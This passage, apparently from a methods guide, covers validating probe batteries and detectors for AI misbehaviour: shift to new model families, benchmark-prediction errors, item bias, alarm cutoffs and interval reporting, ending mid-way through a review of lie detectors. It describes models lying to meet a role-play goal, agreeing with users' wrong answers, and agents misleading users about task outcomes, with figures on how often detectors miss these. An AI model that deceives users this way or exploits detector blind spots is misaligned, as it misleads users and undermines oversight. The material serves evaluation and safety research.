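The bootstrap, cross-validation and a random held-out split all estimate how a battery would perform on more systems like the 60 the evaluator already has. Researchers often make the same assumption in their mathematics. For example, *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) treats a new model and the earlier ones as independent draws from one distribution. But the evaluator needs her battery for systems that don't exist yet, and those won't be random draws from the same distribution as last year's models, because developers change the training data, add tools and longer reasoning, and may even train on prompts that evaluators have published.

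Correcting for optimism can't account for these changes. In the partly real pool described earlier, the ten chosen probes have true correlations of about 0.15 with the labels, which gives an AUC of 0.75. If those correlations fall to 0.10 in the next generation, the AUC falls to about 0.67, and data from the original 60 systems wouldn't show the drop. A general improvement in behaviour can also make a probe useless, because it hardly separates the systems when nearly all of them behave well on it.

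Test material also becomes outdated. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) covers 19 open models and 12 datasets whose items have dates. Recent evaluations predicted the models' near-future performance better than older ones did, and older ones led to larger extreme errors. Only the material changed in that comparison, whereas evaluators usually face changes in both models and material at once.

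### Leaving out a family, a developer or a period

Medical researchers with data from several hospitals sometimes build a model on all but one hospital, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. They call this *internal-external validation*, because they already have all the data but each test uses a hospital that is new to the model. An evaluator can do the same by leaving out one model family, developer or time period at a time.

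| Design | What is new in the test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one family out | The model lineage | AUC and number of pairs for each family, the spread beyond chance, and the likely range for the next family |
| Leave one developer out | The developer's data and training methods | The same for each developer, and the AUC when equally many families from mixed developers are left out |
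| Choose on older systems, test on newer | The generation | AUC on the newer systems, AUC from random splits of the same sizes, the shift in average scores, and the number of probes that no longer vary |

The evaluator leaves out each of the 12 families in turn, chooses ten probes on the other 11, and scores the five systems in the family left out. The six-fold scheme described earlier also kept families together, but it produced only an average, which could hide a family on which the battery fails.

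The AUC for a single family is very noisy. If two members misbehave and three don't, it rests on six pairs, and chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 0.25. Suppose that in the invented example the 12 AUCs average 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Subtracting the chance variance leaves $\sqrt{0.30^2-0.25^2}$, or about 0.17, for real differences between families. The average itself has a standard error of 0.30/√12, or 0.09. The likely range for the next family has to include both:

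$$0.72 \pm 2.2\sqrt{0.17^2+0.09^2} = 0.72 \pm 0.42$$

This runs from 0.30 to the maximum of 1, so the battery could even rank the next family backwards.

AUC can't be computed within a family whose members all have the same label. If all the families are like this, the evaluator can leave out one misbehaving and one well-behaved family together. Six families of each kind give 36 such pairs, and she can report each family's average AUC over the six pairs that include it.

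Leaving out all of a developer's families is a harder test than leaving out one family, because a developer's families may share data and training methods. It also leaves fewer systems for choosing probes, which by itself weakens the battery. Comparing the result with that from leaving out the same number of families from a mix of developers separates this loss from the effect of an unfamiliar developer. If one company fine-tuned a model from another's base model, that model should be left out whenever either company is.

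An evaluator who splits models by date should fix the cutoff before she sees any results. Smola selected benchmarks on older models, tested the selection on newer ones, and compared each result with 50 random splits of the same sizes. He removed benchmarks that did not exist at the cutoff from one dataset, and mathematics tasks from another because the program that scored them had changed over time. If an evaluator's judge has changed, she should rescore the old responses with the current judge.

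Smola's results also show why the shift in average scores should be reported separately. On one dataset, a simple method that ignored overlap between benchmarks appeared to predict the new models best, but its lead disappeared when he measured errors against the new models' average instead of the old models' average. When errors are measured against the old models' average, a selection can score well by detecting a general shift in scores, even if it can't tell one new model from another.

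*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) compares the three kinds of split for ATLAS, an adaptive IRT test, on science questions from the ARC benchmark. At the strictest precision setting, the average error in a model's estimated ability was 0.084 with a random split, 0.091 when the calibration data excluded all 321 Mixtral models, and 0.126 when the test was calibrated on older models and used on newer ones. At the two looser settings, the error for Mixtral was lower than with a random split, while the error for newer models was 31 and 38 per cent higher. One family can't show how much the error varies between families, but the error was higher for newer models at all three settings.

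### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

The most thorough study of this problem concerns benchmark accuracy. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods of estimating a model's full score from at most 50 items. It used 19 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and the image-recognition test ImageNet. The main text reports results from at least 84 models for each benchmark, although an appendix lists 83 for some.

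They split the models in two ways. The first split used a random 75 per cent as *source* models, whose responses to every item were available to the methods, and the other 25 per cent as *targets*. The second used the weakest half as sources and the strongest 30 per cent as targets. They repeated each experiment 100 times and measured the average difference between a target's estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The percentages in brackets compare each method with a plain average over 50 random items, and are averaged over the 19 benchmarks.

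| Method | Error, similar targets | Error, stronger targets |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 (−37%) | 13.6 (+203%) |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 (−42%) | 12.8 (about +185%) |
| Lasso | 3.6 (−22%) | 16.6 (+281%) |
| GP-IRT (clustering and IRT) | 3.3 (−30%) | 4.7 (+5%) |
| Augmented inverse-propensity estimator | 3.3 (−30%) | 4.0 (−13%) |

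Searching 10,000 subsets was the best method for similar models, but for stronger models it did worse than a plain random sample on all 19 benchmarks. With similar models, a regression on a single random subset did nearly as well as the search, so most of the method's advantage there came from the regression rather than the search.

The regression probably fails because it learns how responses relate to total scores only from weak models. If no source model scores above 50 per cent, the regression has no example of a model that scores 90, and it probably pulls its prediction back towards the scores it was fitted on. More items don't fix this. With 200 items, the plain average's error on stronger models fell from 4.6 to 2.0 points, while the search's error fell only from 12.8 to 11.1.

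Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each target was to the source models. For two models, they took the share of items on which both were right or both wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and the share expected by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$, and computed

$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two models that each get 80 per cent right would agree on 68 per cent of items by chance. If they agree on 84 per cent, their similarity is 0.5. Almost every method except the plain average tended to have larger errors on targets less similar to the sources.

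They conclude that doubling a random sample from 50 items to 100 beats every other method, even when the models are similar. Their averages don't support this for similar models, where the search had an error of 2.7 points with 50 items and random sampling had 3.3 with 100. The claim does hold for stronger models, where random sampling had an error of 3.1 points with 100 items and the best method with 50 had 4.0.

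### The augmented inverse-propensity estimator

The only method that beat the plain average in both settings was *augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), which statisticians developed for missing data. The missing data here are the responses to items that the evaluator did not run. She runs $n$ random items out of $N$ on the new system. She then fits a regression across those $n$ items that predicts the new system's response to an item from the earlier systems' responses to it. The estimate of the full score is

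$$\hat\mu = \bar s_{\text{run}} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar g_{\text{not run}}-\bar g_{\text{run}}\right)$$

where $\bar s_{\text{run}}$ is the new system's average on the items it took, and $\bar g$ is the average of the regression's predictions for the items run or not run.

In a hypothetical example, a new system gives the bad response to 30 per cent of 50 probes drawn at random from a pool of 500. The regression's predictions also average 30 per cent on those 50, but they average 24 per cent on the other 450 because the sample happened to contain a higher proportion of probes that earlier systems failed. The estimate for the whole pool is 0.30 + 0.9 × (0.24 − 0.30), or about 25 per cent. If the earlier systems' results don't help predict the new system's, the regression predicts 30 per cent for every probe and the estimate stays at 30 per cent.

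The methods that failed learned a rule from the old systems and applied it to the new one. AIPW uses the new system's own responses to learn which old systems it resembles, so it loses much less accuracy when the new system is unusual. Its gain still depends on how closely the new system resembles the old ones. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items had a lower average error than a plain average of 100 items, but a higher average error for the least similar models. The gain also shrinks as tests get longer. Between 50 and 200 items, it fell from 30 to 12 per cent for similar models and from 13 to 2 per cent for stronger ones.

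These results apply only partly to a battery of tests for misbehaviour. The main warning still holds: a selection that performs best on familiar systems can do much worse than others on unfamiliar ones, and random splits of the familiar systems won't reveal this. But the study measures errors in a score, while AUC depends only on how systems are ranked. A method that underestimated every strong model by the same 15 points would still rank those models correctly against each other. Stronger models also don't necessarily behave worse.

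Random sampling estimates only the pool score, so it isn't a safe fallback either for an evaluator who wants to predict misbehaviour. AIPW has the same limitation. It also requires a random sample, so she can't apply it to ten probes she chose for their results.

### Later methods

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes BestRand, which makes little use of earlier models. To choose $k$ items, it draws $4k$ at random and runs five reference models on them. It then draws 128 random sets of $k$ from these and keeps the set on which the five models' average scores are closest to their averages on all $4k$. The new model's score is its plain average on that set, which avoids the errors a fitted rule could introduce.

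Ling and colleagues tested it under several shifts, with the following average errors in percentage points.

| Earlier models → new models | Random | ZipBench | TinyBenchmarks | BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring → high-scoring | 2.02 | 2.43 | 2.46 | 1.74 |
| Some families → other families | 1.97 | 2.16 | 2.20 | 1.70 |
| Past → future | 2.01 | 2.15 | 2.27 | 1.73 |

ZipBench and TinyBenchmarks choose items by clustering, and TinyBenchmarks is the source of the GP-IRT method in the previous comparison. Both did worse than random items, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues, but the gap was much smaller than for the regressions in that study. Ling and colleagues report that BestRand cuts the error under shifts by 21.8 per cent, averaged over comparisons with three other methods. Compared with random items alone, the cut is about 13 per cent. Their main experiments gave each method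 only five earlier models, which handicaps methods that learn from past results. With hundreds of models, the best of these methods roughly caught up in the tests without a shift.

BestRand is therefore a modest improvement for an evaluator who wants a substitute for the whole pool, but it has not been tested on predicting misbehaviour. Choosing probes without looking at responses also avoids fitting the selection to the quirks of old systems.

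### When a probe means something different in one family

A battery can also fail on a new family because one of its probes no longer measures the same thing. Suppose a probe gives a coding agent a check it can't pass and flags any final message that doesn't mention the failure. If one family usually records failures in a log file instead, the probe will flag honest systems in that family. Psychologists call this *differential item functioning* (DIF). It occurs when systems from two groups have the same level of a trait but different chances of giving a particular response. A family that simply behaves worse does not show DIF, because its members differ in the trait itself.

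The *Mantel-Haenszel* test divides systems into bands by their estimated trait level and compares the groups within each band. In band $k$, let $A_k$ systems of the first group pass the item and $B_k$ fail it, let $C_k$ of the second pass and $D_k$ fail, and let $N_k$ be the total. The combined odds ratio is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_kD_k/N_k}{\sum_k B_kC_k/N_k}$$

The ratio is 1 if the item works the same way for both groups. In an invented example, each band has ten systems from each group. In the lower band, 2 systems from the first group and 5 from the second pass the item. In the upper band, 5 from the first group and 8 from the second pass. The ratio is 1/4, so at the same trait level the first group's odds of passing are a quarter of the second's.

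Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied this test to HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. Three of its four sets of harmful requests were nearly useless for comparing models, because their average pass rates were between 92 and 94 per cent. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67 per cent, so they analysed 81 models' responses to 398 of its items. They set the cutoff for a flag by simulating 5,000 datasets without DIF and recording the largest statistic in each.

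HarmBench mixes direct harmful requests, requests with a long context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal, 13 items showed DIF. When they matched the models separately on each type of request, only one item did. A second test found DIF in 17 items with the overall matching and in two with the separate matching. Most of the apparent DIF may therefore have come from adding unlike behaviours into one score. Two models with the same total can have very different results on copyright, which makes each copyright item look biased. A statistical model with a separate trait for each type of request also predicted held-out responses better than any with a single trait.

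This does not rule out differences between developers. The separate scores use the same items being tested, so they can absorb a real difference. Models from one developer are not independent cases, which could inflate the original count of 13. Other differences could be missed because the groups are small. By a rough calculation, a difference in pass rates would need to be about 70 percentage points to stand out among 398 items with groups of 21 and 11. With five systems in a family, the invented evaluator will usually learn more from reading a probe's responses than from testing it for DIF.

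### Recalibrating the score or choosing new probes

When a battery does badly on new systems, the evaluator should check the judge first. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that judges trained on older models' answers had trouble assessing answers from newer, stronger models. Retraining on newer answers helped, and the retrained judges could still assess older answers to some degree. The probes may be fine if people disagree with the judge mostly on new answers.

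If the judge is sound, the next check is whether the battery still ranks the new systems correctly. *Recalibration* keeps the probes and changes only how the evaluator converts their total into a conclusion. It is enough when scores have shifted but the battery still ranks systems correctly within the new generation. Suppose the battery has an AUC of 0.75 within each generation, but every new system scores one within-group standard deviation higher than an equally well-behaved old one. A misbehaving old system would outscore a well-behaved new one only 49 per cent of the time, while a misbehaving new system would outscore a well-behaved old one 92 per cent of the time. Subtracting the shift from the new systems' scores returns both figures to 75 per cent.

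The evaluator has to estimate the shift from labelled new systems, comparing well-behaved new systems with well-behaved old ones and misbehaving new systems with misbehaving old ones. Setting each family's average score to zero instead would hide a family in which every member misbehaves. With five well-behaved new systems, the estimated shift has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations, or more if the systems are related. If she turns scores into probabilities with a logistic regression, this correction changes the intercept. Changing the slope too makes the probabilities more or less extreme, but it requires more labelled systems and can't improve the ranking.

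The evaluator needs new probes when the current ones no longer rank systems correctly, or when nearly all new systems give the same response, as on three of the HELM Safety sets. The AUC may not show whether the ranking still holds, because ten misbehaving and ten well-behaved new systems are too few to tell 0.75 from 0.60. She can count the probes whose responses no longer vary without needing any labels. She can also run 40 random probes from the pool alongside the chosen ten to measure how closely a new system resembles the earlier ones before she relies on its score.

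If only one probe has failed, she may be able to repair its scoring rule and rescore every system. If she replaces probes, she has to repeat the selection and all the validation. She should also run the old and new batteries on some of the same systems, or she won't be able to compare scores from before and after the change.

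## Setting an alarm threshold and stating what a result means

An AUC measures how well a battery ranks many systems, but a developer about to release one system needs to know whether that system's score is high enough to act on. The evaluator picks a cutoff and treats any score above it as an alarm. *Sensitivity* is the share of misbehaving systems that trigger the alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of well-behaved systems that do. Medical papers usually report *specificity*, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Raising the cutoff lowers both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate.

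The *positive predictive value* is the chance that a system that triggers an alarm misbehaves. The two figures alone don't determine it, because it also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all systems that misbehave.

### What an alarm means when few systems misbehave

In an invented example, a battery has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and 2 per cent of systems misbehave. Of 1,000 systems, 20 misbehave, and the battery catches 16 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 49 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 65 alarms are right, or about one in four. With a base rate of $\pi$, a sensitivity of $Se$ and a false-alarm rate of $F$, the predictive value is

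$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\pi\,Se}{\pi\,Se+(1-\pi)F}$$

The same battery gives very different results at other base rates.

| Systems that misbehave | Alarms that are right | Systems without an alarm that misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 17% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |

The hypothetical evaluator would see the first row in her own data, because half of her 60 systems misbehave. At a base rate of 2 per cent, an alarm is a reason to investigate but falls far short of showing that the system misbehaves. The 0.4 per cent rate of misbehaviour among systems without an alarm is less reassuring than it looks, because the rate was only 2 per cent before testing.

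A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If another battery with the same error rates tested the 65 systems, about 13 misbehaving and two or three well-behaved ones would trigger both alarms, so 84 per cent of double alarms would be right. Requiring both alarms would catch only 64 per cent of misbehaving systems, however. Running the same ten probes again would help much less, because a well-behaved system whose odd habit triggered the alarm once would probably trigger it again.

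The evaluator rarely knows the base rate, and the share of systems that trigger the alarm gives a poor estimate of it. If 6.5 per cent of systems trigger the alarm, the error rates above imply a base rate of (6.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 2 per cent. But the estimate rises to 3.3 per cent if the false-alarm rate is really 4 per cent, and falls to 0.7 per cent if it is 6 per cent. She should therefore report the predictive value for a range of base rates.

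### Weak detection behind a high AUC

When misbehaviour is rare, only cutoffs with few false alarms are useful. The AUC averages over all cutoffs, including those that would flag half of the well-behaved systems, so it can be high even if the battery detects little misbehaviour at the useful cutoffs.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures such as a conflicting order or a broken tool. A language model judged whether each agent's report misled the user. The researchers also trained a detector for explicit false claims, which had an AUC of 0.979 when tested on 37 runs with such claims and 295 without. The detector caught all of the runs with false claims at a cutoff with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, 56.8 per cent of them at a 2 per cent rate, and 18.9 per cent at a 1 per cent rate. If the scores of the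 two groups of runs had followed normal curves of equal width, the same AUC would have meant catching 79 per cent at the 2 per cent rate and 71 per cent at the 1 per cent rate.

Zhang and colleagues counted detections per run but set the false-alarm rates per neutral turn, so the two kinds of rate are not directly comparable. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so more than 2 per cent of honest runs may contain a false alarm. If the AUC of 0.979 compares whole runs, that share can be at most about 5 per cent. The detection rate of 56.8 per cent comes from only 37 runs, of which 21 were detected, and its 95 per cent interval is about 41 to 71 per cent.

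The detector reads the internal activations of a model that replays the transcripts, so its results don't indicate how well a battery of prompts would detect deception. Only the lesson about measurement applies to a battery, and there the problem is usually worse. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the invented example's 80 per cent sensitivity and 5 per cent false-alarm rate require an AUC of about 0.96. Under the same assumption, a battery with an AUC of 0.75 would catch only about 24 per cent of misbehaving systems at that false-alarm rate.

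### Choosing a cutoff by its consequences

Evaluators often pick the cutoff that classifies the most systems correctly. At a base rate of 2 per cent, they would then choose no alarm over the invented battery, because having no alarm classifies 98 per cent of systems correctly and the battery classifies 94.7 per cent.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, point out that maximising accuracy treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally costly. They derive the cutoff from the consequences instead. If a false alarm costs $C$ and catching a real case saves $B$, acting on a case with risk $p$ is worthwhile when $pB$ exceeds $(1-p)C$, so the cutoff is

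$$t=\frac{C}{C+B}$$

In one example, a model predicts whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. If the harm of a needless operation is set at 5 and the benefit of catching a cancer at 80, the cutoff is 6 per cent risk. At that cutoff, the model caught 98 per cent of cancers and raised false alarms on 39 per cent of benign tumours. The cutoff that minimised the number of errors was 31 per cent. It reduced false alarms to 15 per cent of benign tumours but caught only 88 per cent of cancers, so it missed about six times as many cancers as the 6 per cent cutoff.

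The formula needs accurate probabilities, which an evaluator with 60 systems doesn't have, but she can still weigh the errors. The invented battery causes 49 needless investigations for 16 catches, so it is worth using only if one catch matters more than avoiding about three needless investigations. Investigating all 1,000 systems would catch four more but add 931 needless investigations, or about 233 for each extra catch. If a catch matters more than avoiding that many, investigating every system is better than using the battery. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) weighs errors in the same way, using a measure called *net benefit* to compare a model with treating everyone and treating no one.

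### Optimism from the cutoff

Even a noise score looks slightly useful at the cutoff that best suits the sample, as in the earlier example where one reached 57 per cent accuracy. Researchers who study diagnostic tests usually choose the cutoff that maximises the *Youden index*, which is sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, and this inflates the results even for tests that work. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) reports simulations of a test whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 84 per cent. Both appeared to be about 90 per cent in studies of 40 people, and 86 per cent in studies of 200.

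Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, found the same bias in real data. They pooled 44,503 people from 100 studies, 4,541 of whom had major depression, and treated them as a whole population. The best cutoff in that population was 8. They then drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes and chose the best cutoff in each sample.

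| People in sample | Range of chosen cutoffs | Sensitivity overstated by (points) | With the cutoff fixed at 8 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 6.4 | −0.8 |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 1.8 | −0.1 |

Specificity was off by less than one point on average. Sensitivity was off by more, partly because a sample of 100 contained only about ten people with depression. If an evaluator has equal numbers of misbehaving and well-behaved systems, both figures will probably be inflated, as they were in the simulations by Leeflang and colleagues.

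Unstable cutoffs can also look like real differences between populations. *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints* cites a review in which 27 studies of one depression questionnaire arrived at 17 different best cutoffs, between 7 and 27. Levis and colleagues argue that chance often produces such disagreement. Cutoffs can be unstable even when the AUC is stable. In *Beyond Modified Transudates*, a study of a blood analyser's index for a disease in cats, the middle 95 per cent of bootstrap AUCs ran from 0.924 to 0.990, while the best cutoff ranged from 3.62 to 17.42.

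The optimism from choosing a battery's probes also distorts its cutoff. In the partly real pool described earlier, the ten chosen probes correlate with the labels at 0.40 in the development data, but their true correlation is only 0.15. Suppose the evaluator sets the cutoff to give a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent in her development data. By the same approximate calculation as before, the sensitivity in those data is 87 per cent. On new systems, the false-alarm rate rises to about 23 per cent and the sensitivity falls to 59 per cent. At a base rate of 2 per cent, she would expect one alarm in four to be right, but only one in 20 would be.

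### Resampling the cutoff or fixing it beforehand

The family bootstrap described earlier can measure this optimism if the evaluator also sets the cutoff again in each resample. Each time, she records the cutoff and its sensitivity and false-alarm rate on the left-out families. The spread of the cutoffs across resamples shows how arbitrary her original choice was.

The program *cutpointr* (Thiele and Hirschfeld, 2020) does this for a score that is already fixed. Its example uses a suicide-risk questionnaire completed by 532 people, 36 of whom had attempted suicide. The best cutoff was 2, and 777 of 1,000 resamples gave the same value. Sensitivity plus specificity had a median of 1.76 in the resamples and 1.72 on the people left out of them, so the optimism was small. The sample was large, and the observed scores ran only from 0 to 11, which left few cutoffs to choose from. A count of bad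 responses to ten probes has a similar advantage, because it also allows few cutoffs.

Some rules for choosing a cutoff also give steadier results than others. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, the best cutoff under the Youden index is halfway between the two averages. In simulations with normal scores, Thiele and Hirschfeld found that a rule based on fitted normal curves was about as accurate with 30 cases as a direct search for the best cutoff was with 1,000. The fitted-curve rule gave wrong cutoffs when the scores were skewed. Averaging the best cutoffs from many resamples worked well in small samples, whether the scores were normal or skewed.

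Fixing the cutoff beforehand avoids the optimism that comes from fitting it to the results, but the evaluator can hardly choose a sensible score before she knows which ten probes she will use. She can instead fix a rule for setting the cutoff and apply it to systems that played no part in selecting the probes. For example, she could run the finished battery on 19 new well-behaved systems, set the cutoff at their highest score, and raise an alarm only above it. If the systems are independent, the next well-behaved system is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent on average, but it would exceed 15 per cent for about one set of 19 in every 20. She then needs further systems to test the battery at that cutoff.

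### What a perfect result on a few systems allows

Suppose the invented battery catches all ten misbehaving systems in a new test and raises no false alarms on 30 well-behaved ones. If its true sensitivity were $p$, it would catch ten out of ten with probability $p^{10}$. The exact two-sided 95 per cent interval, known as *Clopper–Pearson*, extends down to the $p$ at which this probability is 2.5 per cent:

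$$p = 0.025^{1/10} = 0.69$$

The battery could miss three misbehaving systems in ten. For the false-alarm rate, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is $1-0.05^{1/30}$, or 9.5 per cent. If both true rates were at these limits and 2 per cent of systems misbehaved, only about 13 per cent of alarms would be correct, even though the battery made no errors in the test. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent, the evaluator would need to test 299 well-behaved systems without a false alarm.

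The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails here because it gives 100 per cent plus or minus zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small evaluations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method, scored best on simulated yes-or-no data. For ten out of ten, their lower limits are 72 and 78 per cent. The exact interval is more cautious, which suits a claim about safety. The evaluator should name her method, because the choice changes the lower limit by up to nine points.

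All three intervals are calculated as if the ten systems were independent. If the systems came from two families whose members always respond alike, she would effectively have caught two out of two, and the exact lower limit would be 16 per cent.

### Correcting predicted risks for a new base rate

Some evaluators convert the score into a probability of misbehaviour. These probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, a quarter of the systems given a 25 per cent risk misbehave. A model fitted to a sample in which half the systems misbehave will give risks that are far too high when used on a population where only 2 per cent do, even if it ranks systems just as well.

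Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this with data on ovarian tumours. Of the 2,695 women in their training data, 518 had cancer. They fitted models to the original data and to versions balanced in three different ways, then checked the predictions on other women. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. They also computed the *calibration intercept*, the amount to add to every predicted log odds to make the predictions right on average. It was about 0.05 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it, so the balanced models overstated the odds of cancer roughly fourfold. The shift is close to what the change in base rate alone would produce, since the log odds of cancer were ln(518/2,177) = −1.44 in the original data and zero after balancing.

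Bayes' rule gives the correction. If $\pi_0$ is the share of misbehaving systems in the development sample and $\pi_1$ the share among the systems the evaluator will test, then

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\ln\frac{\pi_1}{1-\pi_1}-\ln\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the predicted risk and $p_1$ the corrected one. With a balanced sample the last term is zero, and a base rate of 2 per cent divides the odds by 49. A predicted risk of 90 per cent, or odds of 9, becomes odds of 0.18 and a risk of about 16 per cent. If the base rate were 1 per cent the corrected risk would be 8 per cent, and if it were 5 per cent it would be 32.

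An evaluator could also estimate the intercept directly by testing a random sample of systems, but a sample of 100 would include only about two that misbehave. The formula doesn't need such a sample, but it assumes that misbehaving systems score the same in both populations, and that well-behaved systems do too. It leaves the calibration slope unchanged, so it doesn't correct for overfitting.

### What a validation report should contain

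Wang, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUC*, argue that a medical model with a high AUC but poor calibration and no net benefit isn't ready for use. A battery's report should likewise let readers judge the decisions based on its scores, as well as how well it ranks systems. An invented result might read: "On 40 systems from eight new families, the battery caught 8 of 10 misbehaving systems (exact 95 per cent interval 44 to 97 per cent) and raised false alarms on 2 of 30 well-behaved ones (1 to 22 per cent). If 2 per cent of systems misbehave, about one in five alarms will be correct." These intervals ignore similarity between systems in the same family, so the report should state this or give wider intervals.

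The full report should include:

- the misbehaviour that the battery is meant to predict, how investigators labelled it, and what they knew of the probe results;
- the number of systems, families and developers, and how many of the systems misbehave;
- the number of candidate probes before any filtering, and every battery and cutoff that the evaluator tried;
- the exact probes, scoring rule, judge version and sampling settings, under restricted access if publication would spoil the probes;
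- the apparent AUC beside the corrected one, with the steps that each resample or fold repeated, and the AUC that the same procedure gives with shuffled labels;
- results on systems that had no part in the selection, separately for each family and for newer systems;
- the cutoff, the rule behind it and the date the evaluator fixed it;
- sensitivity and false-alarm rate at several cutoffs, as counts with intervals;
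- the predictive value of an alarm for a range of base rates, with the source of those rates;
- the calibration intercept and slope on new systems, if the report gives probabilities;
- the action that follows an alarm, the kinds of misbehaviour that the battery doesn't cover, and the changes in systems that would require a new validation.

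## What tests against actual misbehaviour have shown

Correcting a battery's validation score for optimism does not show whether the battery detects misbehaviour outside the evaluator's own tests. Some researchers have tested a small set of questions against misbehaviour that they induced or observed separately. In most of these studies, the researchers did not choose questions by how well they matched the labels, so selection inflated the results little or not at all. The large drops in performance they report come from using the questions on new kinds of misbehaviour. An evaluator who selects her probes using labels should expect similar drops on top of the optimism.

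### Unrelated questions as a lie detector

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a detector that asks a model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after it makes a suspicious statement. None of the questions relate to the statement. Of the 48, 24 are about lying (such as whether it is ever wrong to lie), 10 are factual (such as whether Venezuela is in Asia), and 14 are ambiguous or meaningless (such as a request to pick yes or no at random). After each question, the program resets the conversation to the suspicious statement so that no answer can influence the next. A logistic regression uses the 48 answers to estimate the probability that the statement was a lie.

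Pacchiardi and colleagues counted a false answer as a lie only if the same model answered the question correctly under ordinary prompting, which separates lies from mistakes. They collected 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers from GPT-3.5 by instructing it to lie or to be honest, and fitted the detector's weights on 70 per cent of them. They wrote the detector's questions ad hoc and didn't tune them, so the only inflation in its score came from fitting 48 weights to 1,792 examples, and testing on other lies removed it. They then tested the detector on topics, models and kinds of lie that they hadn't used in the fitting.

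| What was new in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole categories of question, such as mathematics | above 0.99 |
| Lies about one topic only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie (four versions) | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B with instructions to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| LLaMA-30B fine-tuned to lie (four versions) | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to lie (five versions) | 0.46 to 1.00 |
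| Lies that serve a goal in a role-play | 0.76 |
| Wrong answers after misleading examples | 0.69 |
| Agreement with a user's wrong answer | 0.42 |

The goal-directed lies are the closest to misbehaviour in real use. They came from 52 role-plays, such as one in which a salesperson has to meet a quota by selling an unhealthy breed of dog. The prompts gave the model a reason to lie but did not tell it to. If each role-play supplied one lie and one honest answer, the 95 per cent interval around 0.76 runs from about 0.67 to 0.85. When the lies consisted of agreeing with a user's wrong answer, the detector gave them slightly lower scores than honest answers.

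A second version of the detector replaced each yes or no with the difference between the model's log-probabilities for the two words. It raised the AUC on agreement with the user from 0.42 to 0.74. Choosing the better of two versions on the same test data tends to inflate its score, but this version did better in nearly all the experiments, so luck probably explains little of the gain.

The results for each type of question show how an evaluator could have selected the wrong ones. Detectors built on yes-or-no answers to only factual, only ambiguous or only lie-related questions had AUCs of 0.99, 0.98 and 1.00 on new lies of the original, instructed kind, but 0.53, 0.62 and 0.71 on goal-directed lies. An evaluator who chose ten questions using instructed lies would have had almost no reason to avoid factual ones, and her cross-validation scores would have looked excellent. But ten factual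 questions would barely have helped her detect goal-directed lies, because a model that lies to sell a dog still answers a factual question about Venezuela correctly.

Most of the held-out units in this study are lies, and there are far fewer models. All the models come from OpenAI's GPT-3 line or Meta's LLaMA, since Alpaca and Vicuna are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that one cutoff gave nearly perfect accuracy in many of their experiments, but that other experiments needed a different cutoff, which can only be set with labelled data.

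### Later tests of lie detectors

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute retested the unrelated-questions detector on newer models. They refitted it for each model, used log-probabilities, and set the cutoff to flag 1 per cent of ordinary responses. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. A score of 0.5 is chance.

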